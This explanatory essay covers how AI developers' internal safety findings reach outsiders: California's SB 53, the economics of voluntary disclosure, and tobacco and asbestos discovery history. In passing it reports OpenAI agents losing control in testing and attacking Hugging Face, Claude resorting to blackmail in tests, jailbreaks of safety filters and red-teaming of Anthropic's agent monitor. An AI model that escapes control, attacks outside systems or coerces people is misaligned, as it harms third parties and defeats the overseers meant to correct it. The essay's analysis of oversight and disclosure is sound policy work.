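# Internal safety research at AI developers: compelled disclosure and voluntary publication

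## What AI developers know about their models, and how outsiders can learn it

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers with little human direction, more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), that is more than OpenAI had told the public and more than outside researchers had discovered.

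AI developers test their models, monitor them in use and record what goes wrong, but they keep much of what they learn about the dangers to themselves. An *internal safety finding* is a result, test, incident record or assessment about a product's dangers that its maker has and outsiders do not. Cigarette makers, drug companies, chemical manufacturers and social media platforms have all held such findings. Some came out through *voluntary publication*, where the company chooses what to release and when. Others came out through *compelled disclosure*, where a court, statute, regulator or subpoena requires the company to release them, either to the public or only to an authority. People have long asked whether compelling companies in those industries to disclose findings reveals more than they would publish anyway, but the question is new for AI.

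In AI, this issue mainly concerns *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, sets the threshold for a frontier model at more than 10^26 computing operations used in training. It counts a developer as "large" if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

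### Four kinds of finding

Evaluation results come from tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. A developer may test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, break into a computer network or deceive the people supervising it. The developer may also have people attack the model's safeguards, a practice called red-teaming.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report deaths, serious injuries and cybersecurity incidents, as well as near misses, where the harm did not materialise. Public collections leave out near misses. The AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI established, held more than 2,000 reports when the paper was written, and it covered only tangible harms from systems already in use. The law is narrower still. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois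 require developers to report *critical safety incidents*, and California's definition includes loss of control over a model only when it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that escapes from a test and hurts nobody would not qualify under that part of the definition, though the engineers who have to shut it down would consider it an incident.

Risk assessments turn results and incidents into a judgement about whether a model is safe enough to release or to use inside the company. In SB 53 the judgement concerns *catastrophic risk*, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

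Research on harm to users covers risks to ordinary customers, such as a chatbot feeding a paranoid person's delusions or giving a child dangerous advice. At least eight states had sued OpenAI over such harms by November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). One plaintiff, the Florida Attorney General, alleges that the company suppressed internal safety warnings. OpenAI responded to the state suits by saying that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT. Outsiders cannot settle such a dispute without seeing any internal warnings that existed.

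### The routes out

The simplest way for outsiders to learn what a developer knows is for the developer to publish it. Developers usually do this in a *system card*, a document released with a model that describes the model's tests, capabilities and risks. System cards began as a voluntary practice but now mix voluntary and legally required disclosures. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, and of the results, by the day they deploy a new model, and allows them to do so in the system card. Readers cannot always tell which paragraphs the law required.

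Developers send reports to a regulator on a schedule or after an event. In California, the reports go to the Office of Emergency Services (*Cal OES*). A *subpoena* is a legally binding demand for documents or testimony, and a state attorney general can issue one before deciding whether to sue. *Discovery* comes later, during a civil lawsuit, when each side must give the other relevant documents. Two rules limit what the public learns from it. *Privilege* lets a party withhold certain communications with its lawyers, and a *protective order* from the court keeps the exchanged documents confidential.

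Audits can be voluntary or compelled, but those of AI developers have so far mostly depended on invitation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein, of the evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses to monitor its own agents. He found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave British and American government testers access to unreleased versions of their safety filters. The testers' findings included universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards for any kind of request. Researchers who test without an invitation run legal risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends protecting them with a *safe harbour*, a rule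 that shields a company or researcher from penalties if they report or test under set conditions.

Leaks disclose information without the company's consent. SB 53 protects employees who speak up only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and only if they go to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not cover disclosures to the press, although press coverage can prompt a company to act quickly. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta policy document with examples suggesting that the company's chatbots could hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Within weeks Meta said that it had removed the language, according to Newsmax's *AGs Warn OpenAI After Reports of Chatbot-Linked Deaths* (2025). The document was a policy rather than a test result, but the case shows that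 exposing an internal document can have significant consequences.

### Disclosed is not the same as public

All these routes end in something that a company can fairly call disclosure. They differ greatly in who ends up knowing. Five levels of publicness cover most cases:

1. Held inside: only the company's own people have the finding.
2. Given to an authority in confidence: a regulator or prosecutor has it and keeps it from everyone else.
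3. Seen by an outside evaluator: an independent tester or reviewer has examined it, often under a non-disclosure agreement.
4. Summarised in public: anyone can read the developer's account of it.
5. Published with data that others can check: outsiders can inspect the record or repeat the test.

SB 53 requires developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) confidential quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models. The statute exempts both these summaries and incident reports from California's public records law, and it limits access to the summaries within Cal OES to staff with a specific need to know. The legislature's stated reason is that such documents may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident, which is a reasonable concern about a description of a working attack, for example.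 From 2027, Cal OES must publish an annual report on critical safety incidents, with the data anonymised and aggregated. Readers may learn roughly how many incidents there were, but not which developers were involved.

Information sharing between developers has no place on the scale. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists the companies in the pilot as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Six competitors can therefore know about a finding that no government or member of the public has heard of.

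The levels show who has a finding, but not how much detail they have. Rein, working inside Anthropic, could see more of its monitoring than any reader of a system card. Cal OES may receive less than he did, even though developers are legally required to report to it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that SB 53 requires summaries of risk but not the underlying evaluation data, and provides no independent way to verify the summaries. Charnock and colleagues favour giving the public a high-level or redacted summary and giving regulators or trusted evaluators the sensitive detail. For example, a developer might tell everyone that it uses a model for coding, but tell only a regulator how its training pipeline uses the model and how long the model works without human direction. This would protect trade secrets and safeguards, but the public would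 have to trust the regulators and evaluators who had seen the detail.

Comparing routes therefore requires five measures beyond a place on the scale: whether outsiders know that the finding exists, how much detail they get, how long it took to reach them, who could see it, and whether anyone independent can verify it. A single document can do well on some of these measures and poorly on others. SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but requires it to describe what it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. Readers then know that information was withheld, but not what it was. Similarly, everyone can now read that OpenAI counted 80 losses of control, but they don't have the details needed to check the number. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the figure is the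 company's own count, not a list of 80 separately confirmed attacks.

How long a developer takes to report an incident depends on when the count starts. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, counted from the day the developer discovers it. OpenAI says it learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI, only when Hugging Face told it days afterwards. Counting from discovery leaves out those days, which most favors the companies that monitor least.

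### What nobody can count

The number of findings each route has brought out doesn't show which route works best, because outsiders can't count the findings that were never disclosed. A developer that publishes 40 of its 50 findings looks the same from outside as one that publishes 40 of 400, and the second may even win praise for its candour.

Each route also reveals a different selection of findings. Companies choose what to publish. Lawsuits follow injuries, so they reveal research on harms that someone has already sued over. Reporting laws cover whatever meets a statutory definition. The Frontier Model Forum argues for keeping these definitions narrow, because broad ones would make serious reports harder to find and discourage companies from sharing early warnings. That may be right, but a low number of reports to Cal OES would then be weak evidence of how often control fails. The findings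 that are disclosed can also be biased. The *funding effect* is the tendency of industry-funded studies to reach results or conclusions that favour the funder, and a developer that tests its own model is both funder and researcher.

A lawsuit can compel disclosure only of research that somebody did and wrote down. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on models that companies use internally, says it is unclear whether those models go through the same assessment as released ones. If they do not, some dangerous abilities will come to light only when the model uses them, and until then there will be no document to demand. NPR reports that after the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important. A subpoena therefore cannot produce the logs that this monitoring would have created.

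Outsiders can sometimes work out the minimum that a company left unpublished. If the company published one number and an authority later compelled it to disclose a larger one about the same events, the company had left at least the difference unpublished. This reasoning applies to the 80 incidents only if OpenAI meant the same thing by "lost control" in its answer to the state as in its publications, and an outsider who has seen only the total cannot tell whether it did.

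### Why so much of the evidence sits with the developers

Manufacturers know their products before their customers do, but with most products this advantage shrinks after release, since an independent laboratory can buy a cigarette or a chemical and test it. The same is true of a released AI model. In one respect, outsiders are better placed to test a chatbot than a medicine, because anyone with an account can probe it immediately, while a drug trial requires patients, doctors and years of work.

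That advantage disappears with *internal deployment*, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before or without public release. Kwon and Casper reserve the term for systems that only the developer can use. Charnock and colleagues extend it to models that customers may also have, provided the company gives them privileged work such as doing AI research, producing training data or evaluating other models. The wider definition suits the problem better because the version used inside the company may differ from the one on sale. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" models, which developers build to comply with any request and use in their own research. They also describe internal systems that can read the company's private code, launch training runs and direct other AI systems. A researcher who tests the public chatbot is testing a different, more restricted configuration.

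Outsiders can also learn about a product on the market without its maker's cooperation, through user complaints, academic analyses, news stories and rivals' comparisons. Kwon and Casper find no such sources for a model used only inside the company, so outsiders learn about it only when the company decides to tell them. Companies sometimes do. Anthropic, for example, published test results for its Mythos model before releasing it, and disclosed a large jump in the model's ability to attack computer systems. It also said that it had used the model widely in-house during the later stages of development. But Anthropic chose what to disclose and when to disclose it.

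Other dangerous industries have closed this gap by giving regulators early access. The American nuclear regulator keeps inspectors on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies must send trial protocols and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. SB 53 requires much less. A developer must publish a report when it "deploys" a model, which the statute defines as making the model available to a third party. While only the developer uses a model, the law requires no public report on it, and Cal OES gets a confidential summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. A federal bill that senators introduced in 2025 would let officials demand code, data and the models themselves, but officials would first have to know which company to ask. Kwon and Casper consider the problem circular, because regulators need information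 to oversee internal models, and only oversight could compel the companies to provide it.

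## Why a company keeps a safety finding to itself

A company that finds a danger in its own product can publish the finding, fix the problem quietly or do nothing. If it doesn't publish, outsiders can't tell whether it fixed the problem, did nothing or never looked for dangers. Economists have studied what buyers should infer from this silence since the early 1980s. They first concluded that, under certain conditions, companies will disclose everything without any law. They later explained why companies often don't, and why a law that only requires disclosure can leave everyone knowing less.

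### When silence counts as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a merchant selling a closed box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The merchant knows the number and may keep quiet, but may not lie. If he says the box holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because if it held seven, he would have said so and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. The merchant therefore gains nothing by being vague and states the true number. Grossman showed that this holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the same buyers again, the seller with the strongest incentive to mislead.

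Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose many firms each sell a product with a safety value, which is what buyers would pay if they knew how safe it was. Every value between 0 and 100 is equally likely. If all the firms stay silent, buyers value each product at the average, 50. A firm whose product is worth 80 loses 30 by staying silent, so it publishes its test results, and so does every other firm above 50. The products of the remaining silent firms average 25, which gives firms above 25 a reason to publish. The average drops to 12.5, then to about 6, and keeps falling until every firm has a reason to publish except those whose products are worthless.

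Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for what he called persuasion games, in which someone with a stake in a decision chooses which facts to show the person making it. The two might be a salesman and a customer, or a regulated firm and its regulator. The decision maker's best policy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that any withheld fact is very unfavourable. The other side then does best to disclose everything. If real markets worked like this, a duty to disclose would add nothing to a law against lying.

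Grossman's argument works only if facts are easy to communicate and verify, and if the reader can tell when something is missing. In his example, buyers know that the merchant has counted the apples. A customer of an AI developer usually doesn't know whether the developer ever tested how its chatbot responds to a paranoid user, so the customer can infer much less from the absence of a published result.

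### When silence has an excuse

In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed that a firm with a bad result can pass for one that never tested if buyers cannot tell whether it has a result at all. Some silent firms are hiding bad results and others have none to report, but buyers have to put the same value on both.

Keep the scale from 0 to 100, and let p be the share of firms that know their own safety value. Call the value that buyers put on a silent firm V. Informed firms above V publish, and informed firms below V keep quiet. The silent group then contains the uninformed firms, which make up a share 1 − p of the market and are worth 50 on average, and the informed firms below V, which make up a share p × V/100 and are worth V/2 on average. Buyers judge silence correctly only if V equals the average of the whole group:

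V = [(1 − p) × 50 + p × (V/100) × (V/2)] / [(1 − p) + p × V/100]

Solving for V gives:

V = 100 × (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

| Share of firms with a finding (p) | Value of a silent firm (V) | Informed firms that stay silent | Silent firms that are hiding something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | 49% | 5% |
| 50% | 41 | 41% | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 24% | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 9% | 90% |

Unravelling returns only as p, the share of firms that are informed, approaches 100%. When half the firms are informed, two in five of the informed firms withhold their results, which are the worst ones. Buyers pay 41 for these firms' products, which the makers know to be worth about 21 on average. Firms that never tested also lose out, because their products are worth 50 on average but sell for 41.

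Companies with no safety finding would like to prove that they have nothing to hide. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) consider whether such a company could hire an auditor to certify that it has no finding. They assume that it could not, because an auditor cannot discover what a company knows. They note that the state is better placed because it can compel testimony under oath and issue subpoenas backed by the threat of criminal penalties. Compulsion can therefore establish whether a finding exists, an advantage that does not depend on how much is published.

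Dye's calculation assumes that buyers read silence correctly. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this assumption in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, using an experiment in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information and a receiver then responded to the disclosure or silence. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld the unfavourable. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and their expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

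Buyers like these make silence more profitable. If they value a silent firm at 50 instead of 41 in the half-informed market, informed firms between 41 and 50 will also stop publishing. The point about feedback is a particular concern for AI. Someone who buys a box of apples can count them the same day, but a developer's customer may never learn what an unpublished test showed, and so gets little practice at interpreting a firm's silence.

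### Why a duty to disclose can reduce testing

Requiring firms to publish their safety findings is the obvious remedy, but it leaves them free to choose whether to look for any. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite examined that choice in 1985 for tests that cost nothing, and Polinsky and Shavell later did so for tests that cost money.

Suppose buyers value an untested product at 50, and a test is as likely to put its value below 50 as above. A firm that must publish whatever it finds expects 50 minus the cost of the test, so it is better off not testing. Now suppose the firm can hide bad results, and buyers still value the product at 50 when the firm publishes nothing. Half the time the result is above 50, averaging 75, and the firm publishes it. The other half of the time it publishes nothing and gets 50. It expects 62.5 minus the cost of the test, so any test that costs less than 12.5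 is worth running. The public then learns only the good half of the results. But if the firm had to publish everything, it would not test, so the public would learn nothing and the firm could not fix the problems a test would have found.

Buyers who understand this will value a silent firm's product at less than 50. Their suspicion makes testing more attractive because it lowers the price of untested products. In the half-informed market, an untested firm gets 41 and a firm that tests expects about 59 before costs, a gain of about 17 instead of 12.5. Polinsky and Shavell prove that, in general, a firm that may hide bad results earns more if it is informed, and less if it is uninformed, than it would under a disclosure mandate.

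Their full model is more favorable to mandates than this arithmetic, because a firm that knows its risk can also set a better price. Suppose a product costs nothing to make and has 100 customers whose willingness to pay is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The expected harm to each customer is either 0 or 40, with equal probability, and customers subtract the harm they expect from what they will pay. If the firm doesn't test, they subtract 20, and the firm does best by charging 40, which sells 40 units and earns 1,600. If it tests under a mandate, it earns 2,500 when the product is harmless (50 units at 50) and 900 when it is harmful (30 units at 30). That averages 1,700, so the test is worth 100 to the firm. If the firm could hide the bad result while customers still assumed a harm of 20, it would average 2,050, and the same test would be worth 450.

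A disclosure mandate therefore weakens the firm's incentive to test but doesn't remove it. The remaining incentive is still too small because, when demand is linear, as assumed here, the firm gains exactly half of the test's value to society.

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better, and they found no simple condition that decides between them. A mandate gives buyers the bad news and stops them from suspecting firms that really have nothing to report, while voluntary disclosure leads to more tests and more good news. If the government could perfectly regulate testing, however, they conclude that it should also require disclosure.

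Real testing rules are far from perfect. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but they need not test whether the smoke is toxic. Regulators write such rules for dangers they have already thought of, and a new AI model may have others.

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) see the same danger in AI law. If a developer must report only in connection with a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum for the assessment, the developer has a reason to skip it or do it less rigorously. A company can also start a study and stop it when the results look bad, as plaintiffs accuse Meta of doing with research on its users.

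### How far the models fit AI

The share of firms with a finding, p, depends on the kind of finding. For example, once most developers publish the results of testing whether their models help with biological weapons, readers can assume that a developer who leaves out the results has run the test, and they will suspect that it went badly. Outsiders can't assume that a company has seen an agent behave strangely in its own systems. Voluntary publication should therefore work best for tests that everyone expects and worst for unexpected findings.

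The models also assume that buyers bear the harm and so pay less for a risky product, but many of the worst AI harms would fall on people who bought nothing. Hugging Face, for example, was not acting as a customer when OpenAI's agents attacked it during a test. A business that chooses a chatbot would bear only a tiny share of the harm from a catastrophe. It therefore has little reason to pay extra for a model that is less likely to cause one, or to penalise a developer that says nothing about the risk.

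*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds that insurers mostly don't yet read silence more sceptically than customers do, though in principle they could, because they pay when things go wrong. The risk from AI agents falls under existing policies for cyberattacks, professional errors and general liability, whose premiums largely don't account for it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at the Lloyd's insurance market thought that their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in a separate survey reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that underwriters are too trusting, as Jin and colleagues found their receivers to be.

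This weakness in the market undercuts part of the case against mandates. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms test more when disclosure is voluntary because good results bring in customers and bad ones can be hidden. If customers don't reward good results on catastrophic risk, the freedom to hide bad ones gives a developer little reason to test for it, so a mandate would discourage less research.

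Developers also test models for reasons unrelated to publication. They measure how well a model writes code or finds software flaws because they want to improve and sell those abilities, and they need to know whether an agent will stay within its limits before they give it important work. A duty to disclose is unlikely to stop that testing. It is more likely to discourage studies that would mainly produce evidence of harm, such as a long study of how a chatbot affects lonely people.

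Two simplifications in the models make voluntary disclosure look better than it would be in AI. Polinsky and Shavell assume that each firm makes a different product, so one firm's finding has no bearing on another's. AI developers build their systems in similar ways, and a weakness in one may well exist in the others. The developer that publishes it pays for the research and takes the criticism, while its rivals learn about their own systems for free. The models also treat safety as a single number that a firm either reveals or hides. An AI developer has many results to choose from, and readers who don't know how many there are cannot apply Milgrom's scepticism to the missing ones.

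### What a company's own records can cost it in court

In the economic models, a bad finding lowers sales. It can also make the company lose a lawsuit, and how much that risk discourages testing depends on the kind of liability.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell show that mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect under this rule. Customers who expect full compensation don't care how risky the product is, and the company wants to know the risk because its prices have to cover it. If customers can reduce the danger by using the product carefully, the company even gains from publishing bad news. It pays for any harm, and it sells less when customers have to take more trouble to avoid harm, so it wants them to take the right amount of care.

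Under a negligence rule, a company pays damages only if it took less care than the law requires. In the model, every firm takes enough care and never pays, so the incentives to hide results are the same as with no liability at all. In real cases, however, liability often depends on what the company knew or should have known, and an internal test result can prove that it knew. Proof of knowledge can also support punitive damages, which courts add to the victim's compensation to punish a defendant, typically one that consciously disregarded a danger. *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* concerned the Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could explode in a moderate rear-end collision. Jurors heard about Ford's own crash tests and awarded punitive damages. The plaintiffs could not have used those results if Ford had never run the tests.

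Ignorance is not a reliable defence, because a court can decide that a careful company would have tested. This is harder to prove against an AI developer than against a carmaker, because carmakers have crash-tested cars for decades, while AI developers still disagree about which tests matter. An AI developer may therefore have more to gain than a carmaker from not testing.

Companies that do look for safety problems have limited ways to keep the results out of court. Attorney-client privilege does not protect the underlying facts, and copying a lawyer into the email does not make an ordinary test secret. Some American courts have recognised a separate privilege for self-critical analysis, a company's candid review of its own failings, on the theory that companies will stop reviewing themselves if opponents can read the results. Other courts have rejected or narrowed it. A safety team deciding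 whether to write a report cannot know which kind of court will consider it, so the privilege offers little reassurance.

Dana's *When Less Liability May Mean More Precaution* examines the same problem in nanotechnology, where manufacturers also knew little about the risks of new materials, and models how a manufacturer decides whether to test voluntarily. The claim in its title is compatible with the result for strict liability, because liability discourages testing when it depends on what the company knew but encourages testing when the company must pay regardless. Strict liability has this effect only if victims can prove what harmed them and the company can afford to pay. A developer facing claims for a catastrophe larger than its assets would go bankrupt whether or not it had studied the risk.

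### Rivals and the press

Safety findings often contain information that competitors want. A report on why an agent ignored its instructions may reveal how the developer trained it, and a test of a model's hacking ability shows rivals how far ahead the developer is. The law protects a trade secret only while its owner keeps it secret, so publication permanently ends that protection.

Safety knowledge sometimes gives a company an advantage over its competitors. Sandhaus and colleagues concluded in 2025 that companies building self-driving cars withhold crash data partly because they regard what they learn from crashes as a competitive edge. A developer that knows how to make AI agents reliable has a similar reason to keep the method secret, and some AI laboratories have tightened their internal rules on what researchers may publish.

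Bad publicity also discourages disclosure. Arnold and Llerena expect that, while reporting stays mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. In 2025, for example, Anthropic attracted hostile headlines when it described tests in which its Claude model resorted to blackmail. Readers could easily conclude that Claude was more dangerous than models whose makers had published no such tests. Unravelling depends on readers suspecting the silent companies instead.

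A mandate has an advantage that Polinsky and Shavell's model leaves out. If every developer had to run the same test and publish the results, the press could compare one company's bad result with its rivals' results. Being candid would hurt a company less because its rivals would have to publish too.

### Good reasons to keep quiet

Some findings are dangerous to publish. An *information hazard* is true information that could help someone cause harm, such as a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious. Similarly, a developer that explains exactly how it monitors its agents also tells attackers what the monitoring misses, and a flaw in widely used software is most dangerous after someone announces it and before users install the fix.

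Privacy matters most in research on harm to users. The best evidence that a chatbot worsened someone's delusions may be the conversation itself, which may include the user's medical history and details about their family. These details may identify the user even if the company removes their name.

Companies also withhold findings for more mundane reasons. Early results are often wrong, so a developer that announced every worrying result from a small test would cause false alarms. Writing up a result for outsiders also takes time that researchers could spend fixing the problem. A good deal of safety work probably goes unpublished because nobody thought it worth weeks of writing, rather than because anyone suppressed it.

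Arnold and Llerena accept that worries about information hazards and intellectual property are real, but they also value public scrutiny of safety failures. After the Hugging Face attack, academics, sceptics and employees of OpenAI and its competitors used the published facts to identify questions that still needed answers. A confidential report to one agency could not have drawn the same range of criticism.

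Most of the good reasons for withholding a finding apply only to part of it, or only for a time. A developer can say that a safeguard failed without printing the prompt that defeated it, and describe a pattern in users' conversations without quoting them. It has good reason to hold back unfinished work until someone has repeated the test. Occasionally the bare fact is dangerous. If a developer announces that a model has found a serious flaw in a particular program, attackers learn where to look. Even then, the developer can privately warn the program's maintainers and publish once they have fixed it.

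## Tobacco and asbestos: what lawsuits opened, 1953 to 2006

Lawsuits forced cigarette and asbestos companies to hand over files, some more than 40 years old, in which they had discussed the dangers of their products. Anyone can now compare those files with what the companies told the public at the time. The plaintiffs got them through discovery, a procedure that people suing AI companies now use too. But discovery gives a document only to the other side's lawyers, and making it public takes several more steps.

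### How a private document becomes a public one

An internal finding can stay secret at almost every stage of a lawsuit:

1. The plaintiff files a complaint, which anyone can read. It usually contains only what outsiders already know or suspect.
2. Once a company can foresee a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant documents. Anything it destroyed earlier is usually lost.
3. The plaintiff requests documents by category. The company can object, and a judge settles the dispute. A finding that no request covers stays secret.
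4. The company withholds whatever it claims is privileged. The plaintiff gets a list of these documents, with dates, authors and general descriptions, and can ask the judge to reject the claims.
5. The company hands over the rest, usually under a protective order. The plaintiff's lawyers can now read the finding, but they can't show it to journalists or other victims.
6. A document enters the public record when one side attaches it to a court filing or shows it to a jury, unless the judge seals it.
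7. A newspaper or another outsider can ask the judge to unseal what the parties filed in secret.
8. A settlement ends the case. Its terms can send the remaining documents back to the company or into an archive.

Most product-liability cases settle before trial, so juries see few of the documents that plaintiffs' lawyers have read.

### The asbestos papers

American courts used to be more open, because federal rules from 1938 required both sides to file much of their discovery material with the court. Reuters' *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets* (2019) describes how this helped Ron Motley, a lawyer who had been losing cases for workers sick from asbestos. In 1978 he found an evidence log that another lawyer had filed in New Jersey, which led him to the papers of Sumner Simpson, a former president of the asbestos manufacturer Raybestos-Manhattan. Motley filed a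 motion that compelled the company to hand them over. In 1935 Simpson had written to a lawyer at another company: "I think the less said about asbestos, the better off we are."

No protective order bound Motley, so he gave the papers to other lawyers, a newspaper reporter and a member of Congress. Congress held hearings within months. A South Carolina judge reopened the case of an insulator who had died of an asbestos-related cancer, because he thought the papers were likely to change the verdict. According to a news report carried by Common Dreams (2024), the judge found that Raybestos-Manhattan and another manufacturer, Johns-Manville, had "exercised an editorial prerogative" over research they funded. *Opinion of the Court* (Ackerman, 1982) records that other plaintiffs used the papers to seek punitive damages. Scores of asbestos companies eventually went bankrupt, and the trusts they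 set up have paid victims more than $30 billion.

Judges then made it much harder to repeat what Motley had done. In 1984 the Supreme Court upheld a protective order in *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart*, a case about a religious group's membership list, and wrote that pretrial depositions "are not public components of a civil trial". Companies relied on that line to make protective orders routine. Since 2000 the federal rules have barred lawyers from filing discovery material until they use it in the case. Reuters examined 115 of the largest groups of injury lawsuits from the previous 20 years and found that judges had sealed health and safety evidence in about half. The judges gave no explanation in 85% of the cases where they sealed such evidence, according to Reuters' *How judges added to the grim toll of opioids* (2019), although most courts require one.

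Al Cortese, who lobbied for secrecy for corporate defendants, argues that a company's files remain private during a lawsuit and that regulators have ample power to get the information the public needs. The law professor Arthur Miller wrote in 1991 that critics of court secrecy had only anecdotes. Reuters' count provides data on how common sealing is, but it cannot show how many injuries earlier publicity would have prevented.

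### What the cigarette companies promised and what they knew

In January 1954 the leading American cigarette companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. Scientists had recently linked smoking to lung cancer by studying patients and by painting cigarette tar onto mice. The companies replied that the link was unproven and promised to support research into every aspect of tobacco and health. They announced that a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee (later the Council for Tobacco Research), would fund the research.

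The tobacco companies' own scientists had fewer doubts. *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999) reports that Claude Teague of R.J. Reynolds surveyed the research in 1953 and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm the link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. His colleague Allen Rodgman compiled more evidence in 1955. In 1958 three British scientists, at least one of them from British American Tobacco, toured the American companies and reported that everyone they met except one person believed smoking caused lung cancer. That person did not formally belong to any tobacco company. Ciresi and his co-authors represented Minnesota against the industry, so they are arguing a case, but they give each document's archive number so that readers can check it.

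The table shows the number of years between each document and the date by which the public could read it. For most of the tobacco documents, that date is 1998, when Minnesota's case against the industry went to trial and ended in a settlement.

| Written | Document | Public by | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Simpson's letter about asbestos | 1978 | 43 |
| 1953 | Teague's survey of cancer research | 1998 | 45 |
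| 1955 | Rodgman's compilation of lung cancer studies | 1998 | 43 |
| 1958 | British scientists' report on their American visit | 1998 | 40 |
| 1963 | Memo by Brown & Williamson's general counsel calling nicotine addictive | 1994 (leak) | 31 |
| 1973 | R.J. Reynolds' analysis of nicotine in Marlboro cigarettes | 1998 | 25 |

These figures overstate how long smokers went without a warning about cancer. Teague and Rodgman mostly summarised published studies, and the US surgeon general concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The public did not learn for four decades that the companies' own scientists agreed.

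Keeping that secret helped R.J. Reynolds in court. At a trial in 1960, the company persuaded a jury that a smoker named Lartigue had not proved what caused his cancer. An appeals court upheld the verdict, reasoning that a manufacturer does not insure its customers "against the unknowable". Teague's survey had been in the company's files for seven years by the time of the trial. Ciresi and colleagues are sure that the industry's documents would have changed the verdict. They cannot prove it, but the documents would have made it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the risk.

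The tobacco companies had findings about nicotine that outsiders could not look up. R.J. Reynolds took apart Philip Morris's Marlboro cigarettes to learn why they were selling so well. It concluded in 1973 that Philip Morris had made the smoke less acidic, which left more of the nicotine in a "free base" form that the body absorbs quickly. R.J. Reynolds then started a programme to copy the design. Brown & Williamson's general counsel said privately in 1963 that nicotine was addictive, but the surgeon general did not declare it so until 1988.

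### Putting lawyers in charge of research

To keep research out of court, the cigarette companies copied lawyers into letters and let them direct some of the research. In 1970, David Hardy, an outside lawyer for the industry, warned Brown & Williamson that proof of what a company knew could bring punitive damages and would have a devastating effect on a judge and jury.

*The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* (Walburn, 1999) describes a plan by Brown & Williamson to pass scientific work through its lawyers so that it could claim privilege over the results. In notes from 1978, apparently of a meeting between industry officials, someone complained that they had "abdicated" the management of research to lawyers. The same year, an official at the Council for Tobacco Research joked that it should be renamed the Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research.

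According to a 1992 opinion by the federal judge H. Lee Sarokin, reproduced by PBS, the Council also had a secret "special projects" division in which industry lawyers took part. Sarokin thought a jury could reasonably find that the 1954 promise was a fraud, meant partly to assure smokers that they would hear any bad news. An appeals court vacated his ruling and gave the case to another judge because his language made him appear biased. But after a full trial in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, another federal judge, Kessler (2006), found that the industry had carried out a scheme to defraud smokers. In a passage quoted in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*, she also wrote that the industry's lawyers had made "baseless assertions" of privilege.

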